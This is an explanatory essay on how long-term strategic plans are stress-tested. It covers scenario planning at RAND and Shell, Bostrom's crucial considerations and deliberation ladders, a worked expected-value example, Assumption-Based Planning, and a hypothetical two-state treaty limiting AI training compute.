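# How long-term strategic plans are stress-tested against scenarios and crucial considerations

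## What is a stress test of a long-term plan, and what kinds of flaw can it find?

A stress test of a plan is an attempt to find the conditions in which the plan fails. Water agencies, oil companies, armed forces and governments stress-test plans that they cannot try out first, such as a 25-year programme of investment in water supply or a policy for artificial intelligence (AI) systems much more capable than the present ones. The testers need to find a future, an argument or an opponent's move that would make the plan fail and that the plan's owners cannot reasonably dismiss. They can do this without knowing what the future will be like.

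### Why long-term plans get so little feedback

People usually improve a plan by using it. A shopkeeper who orders too much stock in March orders less in April, and after a few years knows roughly how much to order. Long-term plans get few such corrections, and those tend to come late. In climate policy, for example, by the time a government sees the damage from a bad choice, it has already committed the planet to more. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) point out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for decades or centuries, the oceans warm slowly, and a power station can run for decades.

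The delay also weakens analysts' usual tools. Modellers come to trust a model by repeatedly comparing its predictions with what happened, and nobody can do that today for a prediction about 2100. So, as Lempert and colleagues observe, people often have plenty of analytical help with short-term decisions, many of which they could easily reverse, and very little with decisions that will shape the next several decades.

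Errors with technology that could transform society may be too large to learn from. *Nick Bostrom an introduction*, a summary of the philosopher's work, describes his version of this worry, which is that innovation relies largely on trial and error, and that this process creates more and more catastrophic risks as technology grows more powerful.

When planners have no experience to draw on, they have to create a substitute. Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist who did most to make scenarios a working tool, wrote in Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* that one use of scenarios is to serve as artificial "case histories" that partly make up for the shortage of real ones.

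### The basic terms

One case can illustrate most of the vocabulary. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, tested the long-range plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California.

A *plan* (or *strategy*) is a set of intended actions, with actors, an order and a goal. In 2005, for example, the agency planned to meet growing demand by using 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water. A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is, such as the agency's best estimate of what its plan would cost. A *scenario* describes one way the future could unfold, and people can use it to think with even if they don't believe it is likely. In one scenario, rainfall drops by a tenth, less of it seeps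 into the aquifers, and climate change reduces imported water more than expected. *Robustness* is the degree to which a plan performs acceptably across many different futures. The 2005 plan was not very robust, because when the RAND analysts tested it against 200 sets of assumptions, its total cost was at least 20 percent above the best estimate in 120 of them.

*Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which the parties do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the possible futures are. The 2003 definition by Lempert and colleagues also covers disagreement about how to value the outcomes. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* from GO-Science, the British government's science office, gives an example: nobody knows what the most advanced AI models will be capable of, who will own them, how safe they will be or how people will use them, and these unknowns will interact.

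Much uncertainty is not deep in this sense. Pierre Wack, who ran scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, recalled that its managers often had to decide whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration. They could not know what they would find until they drilled, but they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock structures and familiar ways to spread the risk (Wack, 1985, *Scenarios*). They had no such tools for the future of the oil market as a whole.

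Lempert and colleagues doubt that asking experts for probabilities can turn deep uncertainty about the long term into ordinary uncertainty. Experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, and when several parties have a stake in the decision, each has a reason to favour the probabilities that support its own position.

### Forecasting, scenario planning and stress-testing

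People often run these three activities together, partly because all of them produce descriptions of the future.

| Activity | Question | Starting point | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting | What will happen? | Evidence about the past and present | A best estimate, or a set of probabilities |
| Scenario planning | What could happen, and how should we prepare? | The uncertainties around a decision | A few contrasting stories, and responses to them |
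| Stress-testing | Where does this plan break? | A plan already on the table | The conditions in which the plan fails |

Forecasting is the right tool when the forecasts are good and undisputed, but long-range forecasts mostly aren't good. In 1964 T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer published an expert panel's projections for 1984, 2000 and beyond. The panel expected mining on the Moon and control of regional weather. Lempert and colleagues count seven of its eight specific projections for 2000 as failures. Short-range forecasts do better, but Wack thought this made them dangerous, because managers come to rely on them and they then fail at the turning points. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent.

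Scenario planners write several stories about the future, usually three or four, instead of making a single prediction. The stories differ in ways that matter for a decision, and the planners ask what the organisation would do in each. Writing the stories is only part of the planning. *The current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of the techniques, lists treating the two as the same thing as perhaps the most common confusion in the field.

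In a stress test, the analyst starts with a proposed plan and searches for the futures that matter to its success, which Lempert and colleagues call running the analysis "backward". People do this informally all the time. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials posed "what if" stories to each other to find the weak points in proposed responses. This informal approach can work well when the participants have relevant experience, but it breaks down when the situation is new or the chains of cause and effect are long, as is normal for a long-term plan.

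The same piece of writing can serve any of the three purposes, so its form alone doesn't show which one it serves. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a "descriptive forecast". It describes the group's next scenario as prescriptive, because it will show roughly how the group thinks the American government should act. The next scenario is also partly meant to stress-test the group's own recommendations. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter (a long stall in the field) to an intelligence explosion (a runaway increase in AI capability), and suggests that policy-makers test their policies against the whole range.

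A scenario can also be used to fake a stress test. In *Political-Military Scenarios* (1967), H. A. DeWeerd, who wrote about war games at RAND, listed the legitimate uses of scenarios in defence work, including examining how a strategy functions. He then warned of a use he found far more dangerous, that of writing the scenario so that a favoured weapon or strategy looks good.

### From war planning to oil to public policy

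*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces how scenario planning grew out of American preparations for thermonuclear war and moved into company planning from the late 1960s. Kahn, then at RAND, was the central early figure. He reportedly picked up the word "scenario" when the Hollywood studios dropped it in favour of "screenplay". Soldiers had used the word earlier, though. DeWeerd remembered that in the summer of 1944 a general asked for the "scenario" of a recent military event, and that he thought the general was joking.

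The first nuclear scenarios could be two sentences long. One side launched a surprise attack, and the players continued from that point. Once the Soviet Union could do serious damage to the United States, planners had to think about limited wars, and to explain in each scenario what limited the war and why each side would respect the limits. Kahn valued scenarios because they force analysts to deal with details that are easy to avoid in an abstract discussion. He did not see them as a way to predict events.

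Wack knew Kahn's work and tried the approach around 1970 at Shell's French company. He combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of French oil regulation, into four scenarios, but found them nearly useless because they restated uncertainties everybody already knew about. The first set of scenarios for the whole Shell group had the same flaw.

In September 1972, Wack and his colleagues presented a different set of scenarios to Shell's top management. One family described a coming disruption of the oil supply. A second family, which the planners did not believe, described what would have to happen for business to go on as usual. The planners called one of these the "three-miracles" scenario. The first miracle was that explorers found enough new oil in every promising region at once. Shell's own staff put the chance at 30 percent for each region, so the chance of success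 in just three independent regions would be below 3 percent. The second was that the producing countries willingly ran down their reserves to suit their customers. The third was that nothing ever went wrong that required spare capacity. This was in effect a stress test, because the planners took the company's existing strategy (explore, build refineries, order tankers, expand markets) and showed managers what they had to believe to keep it.

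The oil shock of October 1973 made scenario planning famous, but Shell's success was less tidy than the usual account suggests. The 1972 scenarios had placed the disruption in 1975. By Wack's own estimate, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them, and he is the main witness for much of the story. At least part of what worked at Shell was good forecasting. In the 1973 scenarios, the planners treated a steep rise in prices as certain and left open only its timing, its size and the reactions to it. This fits poorly with the Harvard Business Review's (2013) claim that scenario planning at Shell was never really about predicting the future. The historian Madureira, who asked whether the shock was foreseeable, also credits Wack and his colleague Ted Newland with predictions that "almost succeeded".

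In RAND's later work on long-term policy, Lempert and colleagues argued that scenario planning relies on an arbitrary choice of three or four stories and gives no systematic way to compare policies. They therefore proposed using computers to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, testing candidate plans against all of them, and preferring a plan that does reasonably well in most scenarios to one that does best in the expected future. Such plans are often adaptive, meaning they set out in advance how to change course when new information arrives.

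### Five kinds of flaw

One failure can often fit two of these kinds. Sorting flaws this way is still useful, because each method is good at finding some kinds and rarely finds others.

Sometimes a plan pursues the wrong goal. In *Crucial considerations*, Bostrom describes a hiker who works out how much water to carry and fine-tunes the route, then takes a closer look at the compass. If the compass is wrong, walking efficiently makes things worse. To find this kind of flaw, analysts can search for crucial considerations, which are arguments or facts that would reverse the conclusion about what to do. Running the plan through many scenarios won't help if the analyst scores every run against the same mistaken goal.

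A plan may also rest on a false assumption. In 2007 the United States Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that after a large attack Congress would pay nothing to owners without insurance. Many people found this unrealistic, though nobody could prove what a future Congress would do. RAND analysts varied that payment from 0 to 100 percent of the losses, and Lempert and colleagues report that at almost any level above zero the agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion. Planners can look for this flaw with Assumption-Based Planning, a method from James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, in which they list the assumptions a plan depends on and prepare for the weak ones to fail.

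The water plan, by contrast, failed in some plausible futures and did fairly well in the rest. Its costs were high only when less rain, less seepage into the aquifers and worse effects on imports occurred together. A planner who checked those assumptions one at a time would have found no problem with any of them. Finding such a combination takes a large set of scenarios, usually a computer model to run them, and a measure of robustness to compare the results.

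Other actors may defeat a plan simply by pursuing their own interests. Oil-company reasoning implied that Saudi Arabia would produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985. Wack and his colleagues considered the Saudi government's position and concluded that it would do better to leave the oil in the ground, because it could not usefully spend so much revenue and inflation would erode the surplus in the bank. Exercises with human players are well suited to finding this flaw, because someone is assigned to pursue the other side's interests. The players do have to accept the premise, however. In 1940, the year before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the American officer Matthew Ridgway wrote a war game that opened with a surprise Japanese air attack on the fleet there. As DeWeerd retells it, Ridgway's fellow officers called this too improbable to be a proper basis for a manoeuvre.

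Finally, a plan may lack a necessary step. When the United States sent troops to Lebanon in 1958, it discovered that it had no automatic right to fly over the territory of its NATO allies and had to get permission from each country separately. Such gaps are much easier to spot in a full account of who does what, in what order and with whose consent than in a summary. In scenario scrutiny, the proposer therefore tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The AI Futures Project thinks that many policy proposals for advanced AI fail this test. DeWeerd had a similar rule against great unexplained leaps in war games. He had too often seen writers refer a crisis to the United Nations because they could find no other way to end it.

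## How can a single consideration overturn a whole plan?

A plan can be complete and still make things worse if its goal turns out to be harmful. In his July 2014 Oxford talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom tried to define the kind of discovery that would reveal such harm. He opened with the example of a hiker whose compass is useless because its magnet has come loose.

### What counts as a crucial consideration

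Informally, a crucial consideration is one that would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts if we took it into account. It calls for a major change of direction or priority, not just a small correction.

In Bostrom's more technical definition, a crucial consideration "radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal". Expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. A subgoal is what the plan pursues in order to reach its goal, which stays fixed. Suppose a government wants its citizens to live longer, healthier lives, and pursues economic growth to achieve this. An argument that growth will shorten lives would be a crucial consideration, but an argument that a particular tax cut will produce less growth than expected would not.

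The technical version suits utilitarians because they have a fixed standard for judging actions, which is the total well-being those actions produce. It can't account for the discovery that the standard itself is wrong, so Bostrom uses the informal version instead when utilitarianism is in question.

Whether a consideration is crucial depends on the plan. The loose magnet, for example, doesn't matter to a hiker on a marked path. A crucial consideration also doesn't have to reverse the plan, since a planner might learn that a subgoal is a thousand times more valuable than it looked. When an ordinary assumption fails, the plan usually just misses its subgoal, whereas a plan that overlooks a crucial consideration may do harm by reaching its subgoal.

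Bostrom also describes *crucial consideration components*, which are arguments or facts that change nothing on their own but have a good chance of being central to a consideration that does. The possibility that insects are sentient may be one. There are so many insects that a policy's effects on them might outweigh its effects on people, though Bostrom leaves open whether they do. To act on insect sentience, a farm ministry would also need to know whether its policy leads to more insects or fewer, and whether an insect's life is good or bad on balance.

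### A deliberation ladder, rung by rung

A deliberation ladder is a series of crucial considerations about the same subgoal that push in opposite directions. Bostrom's lighter example is whether to vote. One vote will almost certainly not decide the election, so it seems better to stay at home. But a president affects millions of lives, so even a chance of one in several million makes voting worthwhile. Then again, if the election is close enough for one vote to matter, about half the voters have picked the wrong candidate. Either the candidates are about equally good or the typical voter's judgement is nearly worthless, and in both cases there is little reason to vote. Bostrom continues for ten rungs and says he stopped only because he ran out of steam.

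His more serious ladder concerns whether to put more money into nanotechnology, meaning manufacturing at the scale of molecules. Parts of the ladder come from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

| Rung | New argument | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nanotechnology could bring great benefits in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. | Fund it |
| 2 | It could also lead to new weapons of mass destruction that threaten humanity's survival. | Don't fund it |
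| 3 | Somebody will develop it anyway. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will get there first. | Fund it |
| 4 | The responsible countries are already ahead. More money only brings the technology sooner and leaves less time to prepare. | Don't fund it |
| 5 | Nobody will prepare seriously until a huge project is under way. A project that starts earlier takes longer, which leaves more time to prepare. | Fund it as heavily as possible |
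| 6 | Superintelligent AI or ubiquitous surveillance could remove the danger from nanotechnology if it came first. Nanotechnology would not remove the dangers from them. | Oppose extra funding |
| 7 | A small group that opposes funding will hardly slow the technology, and will lose the goodwill of scientists whose help it needs. | Don't oppose it |

The conclusion reverses at every rung from 2 to 6. At rung 7 it reverses only partly, because Bostrom concludes that a small group should befriend the scientists and try to get some safeguards added, rather than returning to "fund it". By then his question has changed from whether more funding is good for the world to whether a particular group should campaign against it, and the answers could differ.

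Most rungs build on earlier ones. Rung 4, for instance, keeps the premise that it matters who develops nanotechnology first, and adds that the right people are already ahead. But rung 5 contradicts rung 4 about when people start to prepare for a dangerous technology. Suppose a nanotechnology project that starts today would take 30 years, while one that starts in 20 years would take only 15 because the underlying science will have improved. Waiting would then delay nanotechnology by five years. If people prepare from today onwards, as assumed in rung 4, waiting gives them five more years to prepare. If they prepare only while a project is running, as claimed in rung 5, waiting cuts their preparation from 30 years to 15. A researcher could look to the history of earlier technologies for evidence on when people start to prepare.

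Bostrom also assumes that unless civilisation collapses, people will eventually develop every generally useful technology that is possible. If that's right, people can choose only the order in which the technologies arrive. Somebody who thinks the world could avoid nanotechnology forever has little reason to accept rungs 3, 5 or 6, and can stay at rung 2. Writing out the ladder makes such assumptions much easier to find. In his slides, Bostrom replaces nanotechnology with "X-Tech", since much of the argument could apply to other technologies with large benefits and large dangers.

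### Why large goals attract reversals

Bostrom thinks ladders occur most often when someone pursues a very large goal. He compares a thorough utilitarian with a person who wants a healthy family, a successful career and some time to relax, and gives four reasons why the second person should encounter fewer crucial considerations.

A single consideration is less likely to overturn an ordinary person's plans than a utilitarian's, and the best-supported reason is experience. Billions of people have tried to live good ordinary lives and have had plenty of feedback, so they are unlikely to discover that something as basic as eating was a mistake. Evolution has probably also shaped ordinary preferences to fit what people can actually get. But a utilitarian cares mostly about distant times and very advanced civilisations, which nobody has experienced. The same lack of feedback makes long-term plans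 hard to correct.

The examples suggest that the breadth of the goal matters more than the scale of the action. Voting and choosing what to eat are both ordinary acts. *Crucial consideration*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes someone who goes vegan because of factory farming. They then reason that buying animal products causes more animals to exist, and start buying them again. Finally they decide that farm animals' lives are bad on balance, so more animals means more suffering, and go back to being vegan.

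Bostrom's most extreme case is a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everybody a little time. But a more efficient department might bring advanced AI slightly sooner, which Bostrom thought would probably be bad, so the secretary may have made the world worse in expectation.

These ladders of considerations arise only if your goal counts every effect, however remote, because most rungs add an effect that the earlier ones left out. They don't arise for people who vote out of duty or avoid meat for religious reasons. A plan with a narrow goal is therefore much less likely to be overturned, even if it runs for decades. A Californian water agency, for example, doesn't have to ask whether cheap water speeds up AI. But a narrow plan can still be overturned. In the American debate over terrorism insurance, one assumption about what Congress would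 pay after an attack was enough to reverse the official estimate.

Bostrom's other reasons apply less widely. One is that the goal may be hard to understand. If the universe could be infinite, it isn't clear how to add up the well-being in it, or how anyone could change the total. This is a difficulty for utilitarians but hardly matters to a ministry with an emissions target. He also suggests that people alive now may be close enough to a turning point in history, such as the arrival of superintelligence, to see roughly what will shape the future, but too far away to know what to do. How much weight this deserves depends on whether such a turning point is coming.

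His last reason is that thinkers have only recently found some of the key concepts for exploring these questions and are still getting new results from them. If he is right, discoveries should slow down as people exhaust the concepts. *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find* reports on a search of *Essays on Longtermism*, an academic collection, for arguments that were both new and important enough to change what a large funder does. (Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.) The reviewer found surprisingly few such arguments.

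That fits the prediction, but the reviewer calls the evidence quite weak and thinks the most likely explanation is that such books exist mainly to win academic credibility. The evidence should also be discounted because the reviewer set aside about a dozen essays for starting from different moral or empirical assumptions, and a crucial consideration might come from just such a challenge to one's assumptions.

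Bostrom's comparison also rests on examples rather than a count of how often reversals happen. He and other philosophers have examined large goals very closely, and someone who examined career choices as closely might find more reversals there than Bostrom expects.

### From the concept to a procedure

The talk doesn't set out a method, but a planner can build one from the technical definition and some ordinary decision analysis:

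1. State the goal, and the subgoal that the plan pursues in order to reach it.
2. List the arguments that would change the subgoal's sign, that is, whether more of it is good or bad.
3. Estimate how likely each argument is to be right, and how much it would change the plan's value if it were.
4. Decide whether to investigate further, go ahead or drop the plan.

Bostrom's goal is to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. In 2014 he guessed that more international cooperation would help, as would faster progress on controlling AI and a long lead for the leading AI project. He guessed that faster progress in computer hardware would hurt, because advanced AI would arrive with less time to prepare, and people who understood it less well would be able to build it. But he also gave an argument that faster hardware progress could help.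 If some other technology were about to wipe out humanity anyway, it might be worth gambling on getting AI as soon as possible. He was unsure whether economic growth and preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes would help, though most governments treat both as obviously good.

For the second step, planners can borrow existing lists. Convergence Analysis, a research group, published one of the fullest, "Crucial questions for longtermists", in 2020. "Crucial questions for longtermists" breaks each topic into top-level questions, and each of those into smaller questions that help answer it. For example, one top-level question about the best timing for work and donations is how people's leverage over the future will change over time. Under it are questions about how neglected the long-term future will be, when windows of opportunity might open and close, and whether people are biased towards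 thinking that their own time is special.

Anyone planning to fund AI safety research would do well to include one of the questions about AI in step 2. The question is how likely such research is to speed up AI development, and whether that would increase existential risk overall.

The group mostly chose questions that longtermists disagree on and whose answers affect their strategies. It added questions that some longtermists think could change their minds, and others that some seem not to have noticed. It took longtermism as its starting point and left out most moral questions, as well as anything practically all longtermists agree on. These limits kept the list manageable, but they also mean the trees won't help much with an error that the whole community shares or with a mistake in the goal itself.

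A tree also splits up questions that a ladder would combine. Rung 6 of the nanotechnology ladder depends on how several technologies affect each other. Convergence Analysis's published list includes a topic for such interactions but no questions under it. The group didn't try to answer the questions it did list. It suggested that later researchers could map how the answers depend on each other, survey what people believe, or build models that let readers enter their own estimates.

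Zvi Mowshowitz, who compiled a similar list about AI in *The Crux List*, thinks readers should stop and think wherever a question had never occurred to them or they had assumed the answer was obvious. He also warns that people arrive at many such questions by working backwards from an outcome they hope for. He thinks it is usually better to take a situation and ask what would happen in it.

### A worked example

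Suppose a plan is worth +10 unless a certain consideration holds, in which case it is worth −40. Doing nothing is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the consideration holds, the expected value of going ahead is

10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 10 − 50*p*.

The plan breaks even when *p*, the probability that the consideration is true, is 20%. At 30%, the consideration is still probably false, but the planner should drop the plan unless they can find out more.

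If the planner can first find out whether the consideration is true, they go ahead only if it is false, which is worth 10(1 − *p*) on average. The value of finding out is this amount minus the best average result they could get without knowing.

| Probability that the consideration holds | Value of going ahead now | Best choice without an answer | Value if the question is settled first | Value of settling it |
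| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | +9.5 | Go ahead: +9.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| 10% | +5 | Go ahead: +5 | 9 | 4 |
| 20% | 0 | Either: 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 30% | −5 | Drop it: 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 90% | −35 | Drop it: 0 | 1 | 1 |

At 10%, the answer is worth 4 because it removes a one-in-ten chance of losing 40. At 30%, it is worth 7 because it gives the planner a 70% chance of rescuing a plan worth 10. The value peaks at the break-even point, where the planner is least sure what to do. So the best question to investigate is the one whose answer is most likely to change the decision, allowing for how much is at stake. That isn't always the most likely objection or the most alarming one.

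Real investigations are rarely conclusive. Suppose the planner's investigation gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not the consideration holds. At *p* = 10%, its value falls from 4 to 1.4. If the investigation is right less than about 69 percent of the time, it is worth nothing, because even a finding that the consideration holds would leave the probability below 20% and the planner would still go ahead.

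With the same numbers, a second consideration can reverse the verdict again. At *p* = 30%, the plan looks bad. Now somebody points out a second consideration that would cancel the harm from the first and restore the plan's value to +10. If the first consideration holds, the second has an even chance of holding too. The probability of losing 40 drops to 15%, the expected value rises to +2.5, and the plan looks worthwhile again.

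At *p* = 10%, a complete investigation will support the plan nine times out of ten, even though the word "crucial" may lead people to expect bad news for any plan. The tenth time, it will show a loss of 40, but the average is still +5. A planner who expects the next argument to lower the plan's value on average should already have lowered the estimate.

### Objections to the search

The search for crucial considerations has no natural end. When Bostrom reaches the top of a ladder, he asks how much reason anyone has to trust the conclusion they happened to stop at. Part of the answer, as in the worked example, is to stop when finding the next answer would take more resources than the answer is worth. This rule works for considerations already on the list, but it is much harder to apply to arguments that nobody has thought of yet, which need separate treatment.

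Bostrom compares pursuing large goals to playing chess. A player can't work out every line to the end of the game, so they look perhaps a dozen moves ahead and judge the position by rough measures, such as how many pieces each side has and how safe the king is. For large goals, he would like a few similar measures that people can easily recognise and have strong reason to think good. "Maximise expected value" fails because people can't use it to judge whether a particular action helps. The number of people in a room is easy to count, but it fails too because nobody knows whether more is better. The comparison is useful, but chess players learned which positions are good from a huge number of finished games, and nobody has seen the final outcome of pursuing the kind of goal Bostrom has in mind.

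A second worry is that clever arguments can be wrong. A reader of *Superintelligence 29*, Katja Grace's notes on the last chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, commented that if crucial considerations overturn what we feel sure of, we should look for disagreement on exactly those points. The reader then asked how to do this without considering every crackpot theory.

*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, offers the most developed answer. It distinguishes two ways of making a decision. In sequence thinking, you make your best guess on each question in a chain and accept whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, you look at the decision from several perspectives and limit the influence of any that is very uncertain, however dramatic its conclusion.

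GiveWell illustrates the danger of the first approach with the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them). Hanson lists ten propositions and gives each a probability of 50 to 80 percent. Multiplying these gives a final probability of about 0.1 to 11 percent. But if one proposition really has a probability of one in 100,000, or if Hanson left out a condition that unlikely, the result is too high by a factor of at least 50,000.

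Marking down an estimate doesn't always help. In another of GiveWell's examples, a donor compares childhood vaccination with research that might help people colonise space. The donor cuts the estimate for space research by 95, 75, 80 and 95 percent for different doubts, which together divide it by 8,000. Space research still comes out ahead because the initial estimate was so large.

GiveWell still values sequence thinking, which it considers better for generating ideas and for discovering things that may turn out to be overwhelmingly important, but it considers cluster thinking better for choosing what to do. On this view, a new argument can justify an investigation long before it justifies abandoning a plan. Even if nobody can find a flaw in the argument, its supporters have to reduce the uncertainty around it before it deserves more weight.

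This is good advice for most arguments, but it can lead to bad decisions when the possible harm is large. If the planner in the worked example distrusted the −40 and treated it as −10, the break-even probability would rise from 20 to 50 percent. At *p* = 30%, they would go ahead with a plan they valued at +4 when its real value was −5. GiveWell also gives extra weight to normal practice and past track records, which may not exist for a new technology.

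The search also takes time, and delay can do harm. In the worked example at *p* = 10%, going ahead immediately has an expected value of 5, so it is better to settle the question first unless the delay would destroy more than about 44 percent of the plan's benefit. At 30%, going ahead immediately has an expected value of −5, so the choice is between investigating and giving up. But if doing nothing would lose 8 and there is no time to investigate, going ahead is better.

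Acting in several areas at once can avoid some of this delay. In 2014 GiveWell was seriously considering global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, among other areas. It thought it would quite likely recommend giving in several of them without ever settling the questions that could in theory put one clearly ahead. This approach suits a funder, which can split its money, but is usually unavailable to a government that has to decide whether to ban a technology.

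Bostrom's reply, in the chapter that Grace summarises, is to work first on questions whose answers people need early. Much of mathematics and philosophy can wait for later people or machines, who will probably be better at it, but answers about AI safety are worth much more if they come in time. *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find*, a review of *Essays on Longtermism*, similarly suggests leaving the ethics of infinite worlds mostly to future AI philosophers, but treats the ethics of creating and deleting digital minds as possibly more urgent. Even a question that seems able to wait has to be answered before the plan's owners do anything they can't undo.

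## Which assumptions does the plan depend on, and what happens if one fails?

Even a plan with the right goal can fail if something the planners took for granted stops being true. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) attributes many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making. Planners who use the book's method start with the plan and ask what has to stay true for it to work.

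RAND developed the method around 1990 for the US Army, which wanted to know how it should fight up to 30 years ahead. The Army's planners had been projecting the future from current trends. This was reasonable during the Cold War, but much less useful once the Soviet empire collapsed and no single future looked very likely.

### From assumptions to actions

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies a plan. Dewar and his colleagues deliberately left out whether the assertion is true, because people will insist that a judgement such as "the Russian army will be the most significant military threat" is a fact. They think judgements that people have come to treat as facts are the most likely to cause serious trouble.

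To find a plan's assumptions, planners look at the choices it makes and ask what each one implies about the world. If an army decides to stress attack over defence, for example, it presumably expects something about future wars to favour attackers. A promise to produce "the highest quality soldiers" reveals less, because any army would want them. Planners also interview the people who wrote the plan and read their speeches, testimony and earlier studies.

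Unstated assumptions take more work to identify. The planner has to show from the documents that the plan relies on an assumption, would suffer if it failed, and includes no response to that failure. An assumption may go unstated because nobody noticed it or because nobody wanted to raise it. The Army's documents, for example, relied on the unstated assumption that a separate Army would still exist in 15 years.

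Next, planners identify the *load-bearing* assumptions, whose failure would force a major change in the plan. (Dewar uses this term in his later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*. He and his colleagues had earlier called these assumptions "important".) The Army's assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing, but its assumption that it would have allies wasn't. Although the Army had spent heavily on preparing to fight alongside allies, its plans would hardly change if it had to fight without them.

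Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind the Army's draft concept for future warfare, 15 of them stated in the documents. They printed nine of the 23 as examples and thought only the unstated ones were arguably load-bearing. Nine examples can't establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because planners who write an assumption down have at least had a chance to plan around it.

An assumption is *vulnerable* if some plausible event could break it within the period the plan covers. The period matters because almost any assumption can fail eventually. Planners tend to underestimate how fast things can change, or to decide that a change has nothing to do with them. According to Dewar and colleagues, Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch, dismissed it as a curiosity and lost their dominance to Japan. Planners don't have to estimate how likely the event is, so they can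 use the method under deep uncertainty. But two planners can disagree about what is plausible, and the method includes no way to settle the disagreement.

Planners then prepare for the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. They choose *signposts*, events or thresholds that show an assumption is weakening. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard for an opponent to fake. *Shaping actions* make an assumption less likely to fail, and *hedging actions* limit the damage if it does. To find hedging actions, planners treat the failure as certain, describe a world in which it has happened, and ask what they could do now to keep their options open.

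Planners can never be sure they have found every assumption, so Dewar and colleagues advise them to keep the list from one planning round to the next and add to it. The method works best on mature plans with limited resources. Planners who can't do everything have to make trade-offs, and these reveal their assumptions.

### An agreement between two rivals

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that for ten years neither will train an AI system with more than a set amount of computing power. Each declares its large data centres, and the other's inspectors visit them.

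Some of the plan's assumptions need little attention. A and B may expect to keep trading with each other, but that assumption isn't load-bearing, because an agreement designed for rivals could survive a trade war. The inspectors also assume that large training runs use a great deal of electricity, which helps them spot undeclared sites. That assumption is load-bearing, but the amount of electricity these runs use is unlikely to change much in ten years.

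A more troubling assumption is that limiting computing power limits the danger. Suppose a dangerous system would take 100 units of computing power today, and the agreement sets the limit at 10. If better methods halve the requirement every three years, it will fall to 10 in just under ten years, and the agreement will just about last. If they halve it every year, either state could build a dangerous system within the limit after about three years and four months. The planners can see that the assumption is vulnerable without knowing which rate is right.

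| Assumption | How it could fail | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limiting computing power limits the danger | Better methods need less of it | The computing power needed to reach a set score on an agreed test | Keep the most efficient methods secret | Agree in advance how to lower the limit |
| Inspectors would notice a breach in time | B spreads one training run over many ordinary data centres | Advanced chips that B can't account for | Register every advanced chip at the factory | Keep sources of intelligence that don't depend on inspections |
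| No third country can build such systems | A third country buys or makes enough chips | The size of its chip stock | Control exports and invite the country to join | Draft terms for a third member |
| Both governments still want the agreement | A new leader campaigns against it | Late or refused inspections | Give each side yearly benefits that it would lose by leaving | Require long notice of withdrawal |

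The action in each row looks sensible alone, but the actions interfere with each other. If both states keep their best methods secret, neither can tell how much computing power the other would need, and B has a reason to make its progress look slow, so the first signpost is no longer reliable. A might also hedge against cheating by keeping engineers and chips ready for a large training run. B would see this as preparation to break the agreement and might no longer want to keep it.

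Assumptions can also fail together, as in the Californian water plan. The Army's 23 assumptions, each of which either holds or fails, have more than eight million combinations, too many to check by hand. Planners can write fictional worlds for only a few of these and need a computer to search the rest.

### Finding what nobody wrote down

Searching the documents for unstated assumptions is slow, and the people who know a plan's weaknesses may keep quiet. The psychologist Gary Klein described a remedy in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Before the project starts, its leader tells the team to imagine that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason each until they have a full list, which the leader uses to strengthen the plan.

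In a premortem, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed, so a member who explains why is helping and doesn't look disloyal. In one of Klein's examples, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded when the chief executive retired. The project depended on one person staying in the job, an assumption that is easy to overlook and awkward to mention in front of that person. Experiments on whether imagining a failure as certain helps people explain it don't show whether it makes plans better.

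The leader might announce that the agreement between A and B collapsed in its sixth year. One official might write that B expelled the inspectors after accusing them of stealing its AI models. The plan therefore assumes that inspectors can check a data centre without learning anything its owner wants to hide, but the table omits this assumption. A could then develop inspection equipment that reports only how much computing power a site has used.

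A premortem takes little effort, but it can reveal only problems that the participants know about or can imagine. It also usually stops after one round, so nobody tests the changes made to fix those problems.

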